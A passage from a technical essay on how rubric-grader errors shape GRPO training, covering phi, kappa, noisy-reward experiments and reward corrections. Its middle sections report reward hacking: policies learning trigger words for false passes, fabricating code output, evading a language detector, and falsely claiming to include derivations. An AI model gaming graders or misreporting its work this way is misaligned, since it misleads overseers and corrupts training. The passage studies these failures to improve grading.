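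For random errors, whether false passes or false fails do more harm depends on the pass rate. When most responses are bad, frequent false passes push q towards one half, where the standard deviation is largest. If π is 0.15, a grader with a 50% false-pass rate and a 20% false-fail rate gives a gap of 0.60, while swapping the two rates gives 0.70. If π is 0.98, the order reverses, with 0.74 for the first grader and 0.60 for the second. The scores suggest that most responses were bad, so the low pass rate could explain the difference between 16.0 and 14.6 even if false passes are not the worse kind of error in general.

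### Phi and the share of signal that survives

A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a q equal to π, so its gap is 1 / √(π(1 − π)). Dividing the real grader's gap by this one, a step added here to the derivation by Rad and colleagues, gives

J × √( π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)) ) = φ

This expression equals phi. The covariance between the expert's and the grader's binary verdicts is π(1 − π)J, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, √(π(1 − π)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives the same result.

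The result assumes that the groups are large and that, for a given prompt, the grader's error rate is the same across all good responses and the same across all bad ones, though the two rates may differ. The figures below are for the lenient grader.

| Pass rate, π | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under a perfect grader | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.59 | 7.14 |
| Gap under the lenient grader | 1.52 | 1.88 | 2.65 | 3.04 |
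| Phi | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Phi squared | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Fail-verdict precision | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The fall in φ from 0.76 to 0.43 is a real loss of signal, but it doesn't mean the grader is worse, because its error rates are the same in every column. In a large group, any grader's advantages have a variance of 1. The lenient grader's advantage for a response equals φ times the perfect grader's advantage, plus noise with a variance of 1 − φ². Real differences in quality therefore account for φ² of the variance, which is 58% at a pass rate of 0.50 and only 18% at 0.98. A higher learning rate can compensate for the weaker signal, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor.

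Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the ratio of the two gaps is J, or 0.75 in every column. φ² is still the share of the variation that reflects quality, because dividing by a number scales signal and noise equally. The training signal therefore keeps the same strength as the pass rate rises, but it still becomes less reliable.

This partly supports the statisticians who think kappa ought to fall when nearly all cases are alike, because kappa and phi fall for the same reason and phi describes a real effect on the policy. However, phi must be computed within each prompt. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so π and q in the formula are the rates on that prompt. Suppose the policy passes 98% of the time on half of the prompts and 2% of the time on the other half. Pooling all the verdicts gives a pass rate of 0.50 and a phi of 0.76, but phi within the prompts is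 0.43 on the easy half and 0.26 on the hard half. A team that reports only the pooled phi would greatly overstate the training signal.

### Fail verdicts in a group of eight

The bottom row of the table shows where the signal goes. At a pass rate of 0.50, 94% of the grader's fail verdicts are right, but at 0.98 only a quarter are. Phi depends directly on this precision:

φ² = J × (pass-verdict precision + fail-verdict precision − 1)

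where pass-verdict precision is the share of the grader's passes that are right. At 0.98, this gives 0.75 × (0.996 + 0.246 − 1) = 0.18.

For a more concrete picture, suppose the policy writes eight responses per prompt and its pass rate is 0.98 on every prompt. A group produces an update only if its verdicts are mixed. The grader passes each response with probability 0.935, so the chance of mixed verdicts is

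1 − 0.935⁸ − 0.065⁸ = 0.416

The probability that all eight responses are truly good is 0.98⁸ = 0.851. In such a group, the grader wrongly fails at least one response but not all eight with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸ = 0.337. The product of these probabilities is 0.286. The overall probability of mixed verdicts is 0.416, so about 69% of groups with mixed verdicts (0.286 / 0.416) contain no true failure.

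A perfect grader would give mixed verdicts in 15% of groups, but the real grader does so in 42%. A method such as DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards, would keep all the mixed groups. If the grader fails one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, whether the response is bad or the grader made a mistake.

Groups of eight are too small for the formula to be exact. A lone failure can't get an advantage below −2.65, so the gap under a perfect grader can't grow as it does in the table. Summing over all possible groups at a pass rate of 0.98 gives an average gap of 2.57 under a perfect grader and 1.82 under the lenient one, a ratio of 0.71 instead of 0.43. But the lenient grader's advantages vary much more, because nearly three times as many groups produce an update. Relative to that variation, its signal is 0.42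 times as strong as the perfect grader's, which is almost exactly phi. So in small groups, phi is a better guide to how noisy the updates are than to their average size.

Random false fails cancel out over many groups, since every good response is equally likely to get the −2.65. But if the grader tends to fail a particular kind of good response, such as one that gives the correct dose in unusual units, the policy learns to avoid that kind.

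### Training on randomly wrong verdicts

Several experiments have added random errors to rewards that a program can check, so that the true result is known. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a response passed, which makes the tests similar to rubric criteria. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, a new random draw determined whether all the test results for its group of 16 responses were inverted. The model's score was the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems, with correct test results and a penalty for leaving out the code block.

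| Probability of inverting the group | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score late in training | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

At grader error rates up to 20%, the loss is less than one percentage point. The paper's title may overstate the result, because the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say the results don't establish a general level of tolerable error.

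Inverting a whole group is also unusually mild noise. If every response's reward r becomes 1 − r, every advantage changes sign, so a 10% chance of inversion multiplies the expected advantages by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at any pass rate. Independent errors on single responses also have a J of 0.8 at that rate, but in a large group with a pass rate of 0.90 they shrink the expected advantages to 0.62 times their correct values. The four counts, pooled over all prompts, would be the same in both cases.

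The results are consistent with this. At 10% noise, the best score during training averaged 0.891 when whole groups were inverted and 0.864 when single responses were, compared with 0.900 without noise. Only two runs used single-response noise, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, with one random seed throughout. These are the best scores during each run.

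| False-fail rate | 5% false passes | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Plesner and colleagues warn against using their results to decide whether false passes or false fails do more damage, because their design can't separate the two kinds of error. The score is 0.878 with 50% false passes and 5% false fails, and 0.896 with the rates swapped, which would otherwise seem to favour a strict grader.

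For each group, the program made two random decisions. With probability a, the false-fail rate, it turned all passes into fails. With probability b, the false-pass rate, it turned all fails into passes. If only one of these happened (probability a + b − 2ab), every response got the same reward and the group gave the policy no training signal. If both happened (probability ab), the advantages changed sign, and if neither did (probability (1 − a)(1 − b)), they stayed correct. Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities.

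Differences between mirror-image cells, which reach 2.6 points (0.886 against 0.860), are therefore essentially due to chance. Gupta and Joshi cite this paper for the advice to prioritise precision, but its revised version explicitly rejects drawing a general preference from the grid.

In the bottom-right cell, the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.781, even though both error rates are 50%. The noise did not affect the −0.25 penalty for responses without a code block, so the policy could still learn to finish its answers in the required format. The rise is therefore not necessarily a counterexample to the boundary at J = 0.

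*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares random errors with a reward that measures the wrong thing. Hou trained a small model, OLMo-2 1B, for 80 steps on school maths problems from GSM8K, with groups of eight responses. Training with an exact checker raised test accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. When 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped at random, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of that gain. When the reward checked only whether the response had the right format, two runs achieved 30% and 16% of it.

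With 30% of verdicts flipped, the two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain at step 60, measured on a separate validation set. The run with the exact checker used only one seed, so these percentages are rough.

The random-flip and format-only rewards had different error rates. Before training, 94.2% of responses had the right format, including nearly all the correct ones and about 93% of the incorrect ones, so the format-only reward started with a J of roughly 0.07. The random flips had J values of 0.8 and 0.4. The four confusion-matrix counts would have been enough to reject the format-only reward.

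Hou's explanation for the robustness to flips, that group normalisation removes their first-order effect exactly, would hold only if GRPO normalised average rewards. A flip rate of ε turns a response's average reward from r into (1 − 2ε)r + ε, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this change of scale and level. But GRPO normalises the verdicts it actually receives, some of which are wrong. With 10% flips, the expected advantages in a large group are 0.80 times the correct ones at a pass rate of 0.50 and 0.35 times at 0.98. Because the shrinkage differs between prompts, the optimiser can't compensate for it as it could for a uniform shrinkage.

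The same errors lower accuracy much more when a grader chooses among finished answers than when its verdicts are used for training. When a perfect checker picked the best of 32 responses from the untrained model, Hou got 77.2% accuracy. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered that to 53.1%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel, but selection depends on a single winner.

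Tolerance to noise also varies between policies. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that learning succeeds in practice.

### Correcting rewards with known error rates

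A team that has measured both error rates might try to remove their effect from the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The "backward" correction replaces each verdict g, which is 1 or 0, with

(g − false-pass rate) / J

For the lenient grader, a pass becomes (1 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 1.07 and a fail becomes −0.27. The average is then exactly 1 over good responses and exactly 0 over bad ones, as with a perfect grader.

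Group normalisation cancels this linear correction. Four responses with verdicts 1, 1, 1 and 0 have advantages of +0.58 for each pass and −1.73 for the fail. The corrected rewards are 1.07, 1.07, 1.07 and −0.27, which give the same advantages. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1/J. If the method only subtracts the mean, the factor remains and multiplies every advantage by 1.33, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

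Cai and colleagues recognise this problem and insert the corrected values after the point where GRPO would normalise them. Their "forward" correction needs only the false-fail rate, which is 0.05 for the lenient grader. It gives a passed response a weight of +0.05 and a failed one a weight of −0.95. Good responses then get an average weight of

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × (−0.95) = 0

and bad ones get

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × (−0.95) = −0.75

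On average, the corrected update pushes down only the bad responses, with strength J. But the correction doesn't restore the information the grader lost about which fail verdicts are wrong, so at a pass rate of 0.98, three quarters of the responses that receive −0.95 are still good.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-fail rate during training by sending a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small language model and counting how many it overturns. They treat everything the checker passed as correct. This assumption is reasonable for a checker that compares final maths answers, but a rubric grader that often passes failures would need a different estimate.

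Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a maths checker wrongly failed answers because of their format. The gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points with the errors of real verifiers. Both corrections assume that every response in a class is equally likely to be misgraded. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels came from a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes no test of either correction on false passes that the policy can learn to trigger.

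### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation of phi assumed that the grader passes all bad responses at the same rate. If it doesn't, two graders with identical counts can push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses to a prompt are good, and a grader passes 570 of these and 40 of the 400 bad ones. Its false-pass rate is 10% and J is 0.85.

In one version, the 40 false passes are spread randomly among the bad responses. In the other, the grader always passes bad responses that contain a particular phrase, and these account for all 40 false passes. In both versions, q is 0.61. The expected advantage of any kind of response is the rate at which the grader passes that kind, minus q, divided by √(q(1 − q)).

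| Expected advantage | Random false passes | False passes tied to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Bad responses without the phrase | −1.05 | −1.25 |
| Bad responses with the phrase | −1.05 | +0.80 |

Training discourages every bad response when false passes are random, but when the phrase causes them, training encourages the 40 bad responses that contain it. It encourages these more strongly than good responses, because the grader always passes them but fails 5% of good responses.

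At first, accuracy can rise in both versions, since most bad responses lack the phrase. As those responses disappear, the second grader's false-pass rate climbs towards 100% and its J falls towards −0.05. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can change as the policy changes. Their formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but J measured early in training doesn't predict later J.

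In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors like these. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, grading the answers with an exact checker to which they added different kinds of error. After up to 500 training steps, they measured the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
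|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

False passes with a consistent trigger did a lot of damage, much more than the random errors or the format-based false fails. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word and then mostly reason correctly. Once nearly every response contained it, the checker passed them all and learning stopped. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write code that was never run and to make up its output.

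In one comparison, the checker that made fewer errors at the start led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo. One checker passed wrong answers close to the truth on either side, and the other passed them only on one side, either above or below. The one-sided checker started with a lower false-pass rate because it passed only some of the wrong answers that the two-sided one passed. The false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% with both, but training with the one-sided checker seems to have made the policy consistently overestimate or underestimate.

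The reversal was larger in another experiment, this time with false fails. The checker failed every correct answer written in English, so at the start it failed nearly all correct answers and J was close to zero. Training was slow at first but then recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated English words. Measured by accuracy alone, the error only delayed learning, but a team that wanted answers in English would be unlikely to consider the result a success.

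To find what determines the damage, Egashira and colleagues used three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run per phrase. The damage depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and on its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses with the phrase would get from a perfect checker.

| Trigger phrase | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
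|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases that were associated with worse answers caused collapse. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt. Rare phrases that were associated with worse answers tended to disappear before they did harm. Phrases associated with better answers spread along with the correct reasoning, and accuracy stalled below its normal level.

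The frequency of "reason step by" implies that the checker passing this phrase had an initial false-pass rate of roughly 14% and a J of about 0.86. A checker that randomly passes half of all wrong answers has a J of only 0.5, yet it left both models above 80%. J therefore ranked the two checkers in the wrong order, as would any other measure that uses the same initial counts and rewards fewer false passes.

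Whether an error is learnable also depends on the policy and on how consistently the trigger works. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker did it no harm. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the original two models learned almost as well as with a clean checker. The formula for expected advantage suggests that this is because a trigger that works half the time earns less reward than the average response once the checker passes more than half of all responses.

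The training method can make exploitation easier too. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VEPO, a method that adds an extra push towards responses the checker accepts, with a larger push for those the policy rarely writes. This is meant to preserve unusual correct solutions, but VEPO can't distinguish them from unusual false passes, so it would amplify both. A correct response that the checker wrongly fails would get no extra push.

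These experiments used arithmetic and hand-made triggers, so they show what can happen rather than how often it happens with rubrics. Plesner and colleagues used a setup closer to a rubric grader, replacing the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best true score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score later fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising.

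Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Precision depends on how often the policy is right, and each judge graded a different policy, so the small judge's low precision could be partly a result of the poor training and not only a cause of it. Plesner and colleagues did one training run with each judge and don't claim to have identified a particular exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of false credits grew under a weak rubric grader, which also fits learnable errors better than random ones.

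### What to add to the four counts

No statistic computed from the four counts alone can separate random errors from learnable ones. In the example with the phrase, the two graders have identical counts, so they also have the same raw agreement, kappa, phi, J and precision. More expert labels of the same kind would only make those counts more precise.

Repeated grading can show that a grader's errors persist, but not whether they follow a pattern that the policy can use. In Hou's experiment, the program computed each flip from the text of the response, so an identical response to the same problem always got the same verdict. But a small change in the wording could change the verdict unpredictably, so the policy had nothing to learn from the errors.

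It helps to break down grader errors by kind of response. Experts or a separate model can sort the failures by what is wrong with them and by visible features, such as length, a stock phrase or a vague mention of the topic. For each kind, the team can then compare the grader's false-pass rate with its overall pass rate on the same prompts. If the grader passes a kind of failure more often than it passes the average response, training rewards that failure. For example, training rewards a failure with a 70% false-pass rate on a hard prompt where the grader passes 40% of responses, but not on an easy prompt where it passes 90%, because the failure then scores below average.

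The team also needs to know how common each kind of failure is at successive checkpoints. A rare failure that the grader always passes may disappear by itself, but if it becomes more common, that is a sign the policy is learning it. The team can get a feature's conditional advantage from expert labels on good and bad responses that share the feature. This advantage indicates whether rewarding the feature would only stall progress or undo it.

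False fails need the same breakdown. If the grader fails good responses with one feature much more often than other good responses, the policy will learn to drop that feature, even if experts value it. The labels should also record which prompt each response belongs to. Errors across all the responses to a prompt may remove the contrast the policy learns from, or may reverse the signal for every response, while errors on single responses change which ones the update reinforces.

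## From single criteria to the total reward

Most of the calculations so far have dealt with one criterion, but a real rubric has many, and some are much easier to pass than others. Teams often pool the verdicts on all criteria before computing kappa, which can make kappa far higher than it is on any single criterion. Training uses a weighted total of the verdicts and compares totals only among responses to the same prompt, so the same number of wrong verdicts can do a lot of harm or none.

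### Pooled, per criterion or per response

The lenient grader from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, might grade two criteria. Responses pass the easy one 98% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time.

| | Easy criterion | Hard criterion | Pooled in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, π | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Grader pass rate, q | 0.935 | 0.275 | 0.605 |
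| Raw agreement | 0.947 | 0.815 | 0.881 |
| Chance agreement | 0.918 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Pooled raw agreement is the average of the two criteria's raw agreements, but pooled chance agreement is far below the average of their chance agreements, which is 0.80. The chance term for the pooled table assumes that verdicts are random and don't depend on the criterion. Passing the easy criterion more often than the hard one therefore raises the grader's pooled kappa.

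A grader could do that without reading any responses. A program that always passed the easy criterion and always failed the hard one would agree with the expert on 94% of judgements. Its pooled kappa would be 0.88, higher than the real grader's 0.76, although its kappa on each criterion would be 0.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* gives a real example, comparing two of its predictors by AUC, where 50 is chance. One uses only the prompt and the criterion to estimate how likely a response is to pass. The other uses no text and predicts each verdict from the average of the same response's other verdicts.

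| Predictor | AUC within each criterion | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and criterion text only | 50.0 | 74.1 |
| Average of the response's other verdicts | 65.8 | 69.3 |

The pooled figure ranks the two in the wrong order if the aim is to tell good responses from bad ones. (The verdicts came from GPT-5.5, so these figures measure how predictable that grader is, not how well it matches experts.)

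Pooling can also produce a false trend during training. Suppose both criteria start at a pass rate of 10%, the first rises to 98%, and the second follows later. The lenient grader's pooled kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.76 after the first increase, then falls to 0.36 after the second. On each criterion separately, kappa is 0.42 before the pass rate rises and 0.36 afterward.

A pooled kappa can hide poor agreement on single criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini-3-Flash grade students' chemistry answers on 27 criteria and compared its verdicts with those of human graders. In one run of 819 judgements, pooled kappa was 0.593, but kappa on single criteria ranged from −0.385 to 0.932 and averaged 0.52. On the worst criterion, which gave credit for a partial explanation, the model agreed with the human on only 5 of 32 answers. It tended to give this credit when the human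 didn't. The rubric had a separate criterion for a full explanation, so the human graders may have ticked only one of the two. If so, better wording would fix the problem, but the pooled kappa alone wouldn't lead anyone to look for it.

Medical statisticians often test whether agreement is the same in every subgroup before combining them. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes such tests for kappa and adds one for AC1. If the subgroups are rubric criteria, a kappa test could easily detect a difference between criteria that comes only from their pass rates. To find out whether the grader is worse on some criteria, it is better to compare its sensitivity and specificity across them.

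The third option is to reduce each response to one result before comparing grader and expert. In their paper on agreement metrics, Rao and Callison-Burch note that pooled, per-criterion and per-response figures estimate different quantities, and recommend reporting all three for rubrics with more than a handful of criteria. The per-response figure also depends on the rule for combining criteria. If the two criteria above are independent and a response must meet both, kappa is 0.42, because the hard criterion determines nearly every result. If meeting either is enough, kappa is 0.34. The correlation between the grader's and expert's total scores is 0.49.

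An all-criteria rule is very strict for a long rubric. With ten independent criteria, each with a pass rate of 0.98, the lenient grader wrongly fails 40% of the perfect responses, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, and kappa is 0.29. That kappa is relevant if the reward is all-or-nothing. Most rubric training uses weighted totals, and for these the correlation between totals better reflects the reward the policy receives, provided the team computes it within each prompt.

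### Criteria that every response passes

Late in training, experts may pass every sampled response on some criteria. If the grader fails even one of those responses, kappa is 0, however many verdicts match. If the grader passes them all too, kappa is 0/0, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses is undefined rather than perfect. Phi is undefined in both cases because it divides by the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts, which is 0 here.

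*The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* shows how abrupt this is. Eight raters applied a hospital checklist to the same 20 records. On five items all their ratings were identical, so the paper reports 100% agreement and a dash for kappa. On another, they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027.

Two criteria in the chemistry data differ almost as sharply. Model and human agreed on 27 of 29 answers for each, but kappa was 0.473 on "fixed mass of one element" and 0.000 on "combine to form compounds". The published figures imply that the whole difference comes from one answer, which both raters failed on the first criterion. The 95% interval for the second kappa runs from 0.000 to 0.000 because one of the raters gave the same verdict on all 29 answers and resampling them can't create any variation, so the interval's width doesn't show that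 the estimate is precise.

How a team handles undefined values can change an average considerably. Suppose six of ten criteria have a kappa of 0.60 and the other four are undefined. The average is 0.60 if the team drops the four, 0.36 if it enters zeros and 0.76 if it enters ones. Dropping them is the least bad option, but the average will cover fewer and harder criteria as training proceeds. A team should therefore report how many values are undefined at each checkpoint.

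The counts for these criteria are still useful. If experts pass all 300 responses and the grader fails 15 of them, its false-fail rate on that criterion is 5%. We can't estimate from this sample how often the grader would pass a response that should fail. The criterion can still do harm in training even though every response meets it, because any difference the grader finds between responses is a mistake that enters the reward with the criterion's full weight.

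### Which errors survive the group mean

Write the error in a reward as the grader's total minus the expert's total. For response i to prompt x, this error has three parts:

error = a + bₓ + dₓᵢ

Here a is the average error over all prompts, bₓ is the average error on prompt x minus a, and dₓᵢ is the remaining error on response i. A grader that scores all responses too high has a positive a. One that scores answers to chemistry questions too high has a positive bₓ on those prompts. If it scores long responses too high, the error is in dₓᵢ.

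Since a and bₓ are the same for every response in a group, they disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean, and only dₓᵢ can change an advantage. (A method that subtracts the mean of a whole batch of prompts removes only a.)

Agreement may have little to do with this, as an example with four responses and ten equally weighted criteria shows. One grader wrongly passes all four responses on two criteria, for eight false passes, and is otherwise right. Another also gives eight false passes, but all to the two weakest responses.

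| Response | Expert's reward | Generous on two criteria | Generous to two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Each grader makes eight mistakes in 40 judgements, all false passes. Both have a raw agreement of 0.80, a kappa of 0.49 and a specificity of only 0.43. The first grader's advantages match the expert's exactly. The second grader's rewards have a correlation of −0.8 with the expert's, and the weakest response gets the largest advantage.

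So leniency can lower agreement without changing the ranking in a group. This argument assumes that every response gets the same extra credit, which often isn't the case. One reason is that rewards can have a ceiling. If the expert's rewards are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and a lenient grader adds 0.2 to each but the reward is capped at 1.0, the last three all end up at 1.0 and the policy can't learn which of them is best. Rewards can also have a floor. The score in *Autorubric* stops at 0, so a uniformly harsh grader could give several weak responses the same score.

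An ordinary false-pass rate also favours weak responses, because they have more failures for the grader to miss. With ten criteria, the lenient grader gives an average of 5.75 passes to a response that truly meets five and 8.0 to one that meets eight. The stronger response still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.25, which is J times the true gap.

A more serious problem is leniency that depends on what the response says. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. In one run, the policy first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric, then went through reinforcement learning. It began to claim that its responses met the criteria. On a statistical physics task, its response claimed to include the full derivation but did not, and it got a reward of 1.0. Another policy's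 response, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

After 600 steps, a keyword search found such claims in 75.2% of the responses from the first policy. Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark these again, this time telling it to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average reward over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For their preferred training method, where only 1.7% of responses contained such claims, the average fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

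While only some responses in a group make these claims, dₓᵢ includes the false credit, and training encourages the policy to make them more often. Once every response makes the claims, much of the false credit is common to the group and cancels. A team that first measured dₓᵢ at that point might find it small, even though the policy had already learned to make the claims.

Changing how criteria count towards the total does little against this kind of error. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the sum of points with an estimate of overall quality based on the full pattern of verdicts. When its experiments added artificial errors to particular criteria, this estimate produced advantages closer to those from clean verdicts than a simple score did. But the simple score did slightly better when the added leniency depended on response length.

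### Choosing one response out of four

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applies the same split to scores instead of errors, dividing each score into a prompt average and the response's deviation from it. The main test uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 rated each response from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg accepts that they are only a proxy for true quality.

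| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of responses that the judge scored equally | 67% |
| Prompts where the judge's choice was the best response | 31.6% |
| Share of the achievable gain recovered | 21.0% |

In the last row, choosing at random scores 0% and always choosing the best response scores 100%. So a judge with a respectable overall correlation achieved only about a fifth of a perfect judge's gain over random choice.

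Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), which leaves 26% and 19% within them. By these figures, within-prompt agreement contributes only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts have better responses on average, which doesn't help anyone choose among four responses to the same prompt.

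The overall correlation is also easy to inflate. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original four responses. Recalibrating five judges' scores with a curve that never reverses their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the recovered gain.

The gap between the two correlations depends on the data. On 512 maths problems with right or wrong answers, only 30% of the variation in correctness was between prompts, and the correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts. Even so, the judge recovered only 30% of the achievable gain.

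Landesberg tested selection with a fixed judge and didn't train any model. Flipped verdicts hurt selection much more than training in Hou's experiment, so the 21.0% doesn't estimate how much a model could learn from a similar grader. The four responses also came partly from different models or instructions, unlike those in a GRPO group. A pilot that drew all four from a single model had an overall correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovered gain of 2.2%, but it covered only 24 prompts.

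A validation set should have several labeled responses per prompt, because with only one, a team can't separate bₓ from dₓᵢ. If experts label whole groups, the team can compute the correlation between grader and expert rewards within each group. The experts' random mistakes also enter dₓᵢ, so this correlation will be somewhat too low.

### Heavy criteria and long rubrics

A standard agreement table counts every judgement equally, but the reward weights each judgement by its criterion. If errors are independent across criteria, the variance of the error in the total reward is the sum of each criterion's error variance times its squared weight, divided by the square of the total weight. The table below compares three graders on a rubric with one criterion of weight 9 and nine of weight 1. On each criterion, each grader makes false passes and false fails equally often.

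| Where the grader errs | Error rate, heavy criterion | Error rate, each light criterion | Raw agreement | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Only on the heavy criterion | 50% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Only on the light criteria | 0% | 5.6% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Raw agreement is identical, but the typical reward error differs by a factor of nine. When error rates are equal, the heavy criterion causes 90% of the error variance, although it has half the weight and a tenth of the judgements. Weighting each judgement by its points would help, but it would still understate the heavy criterion's effect, because variance depends on the square of the weight.

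Heavy criteria can become mostly a source of noise once the policy has learned them. Suppose responses pass the heavy criterion 98% of the time and the light ones 50% of the time, all independently. The heavy criterion then accounts for 41% of the true variation in the total, but 79% of the variation in the lenient grader's error.

Some methods therefore give more influence to criteria that still separate the current responses. One of them, POW3R, rescales the human weights by how much verdicts differ across responses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* compared POW3R and its own method with fixed weights. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, POW3R raised the share of criteria met by 0.9 percentage points over fixed weights, and the paper's method raised it by 1.7. With two other policies, the paper's method was within 0.2 points of fixed weights. Each condition had only one training run,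 so the evidence for a gain is weak.

A longer rubric does not by itself make the lenient grader's total correlate better with the expert's. With ten equally weighted criteria at a pass rate of 0.98, the correlation between the two totals is 0.43 if both the true labels and the errors are independent across criteria, which is exactly phi for a single criterion. Averaging shrinks the true differences between responses by the same factor as the errors.

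The result changes if either is correlated across criteria. In the table, "correlated" means a correlation of 0.2 between any two criteria, and "errors" are the part of the grader's verdicts that the truth doesn't explain.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent truths | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Correlated truths | 0.62 | 0.43 |

A long rubric helps if good responses tend to do well on many criteria while the grader's mistakes are scattered, but it hurts if the grader's general impression of a response affects every verdict. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* finds that one underlying quality score explains 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts on the same response. Because all the verdicts come from one grader, that score could reflect real quality, the grader's general impression or both. Expert labels on whole rubrics would separate the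 two. Asking about each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* does, should reduce the effect of the general impression, but Wang and colleagues had their grader judge all the criteria in one call.

### When whole groups get full credit

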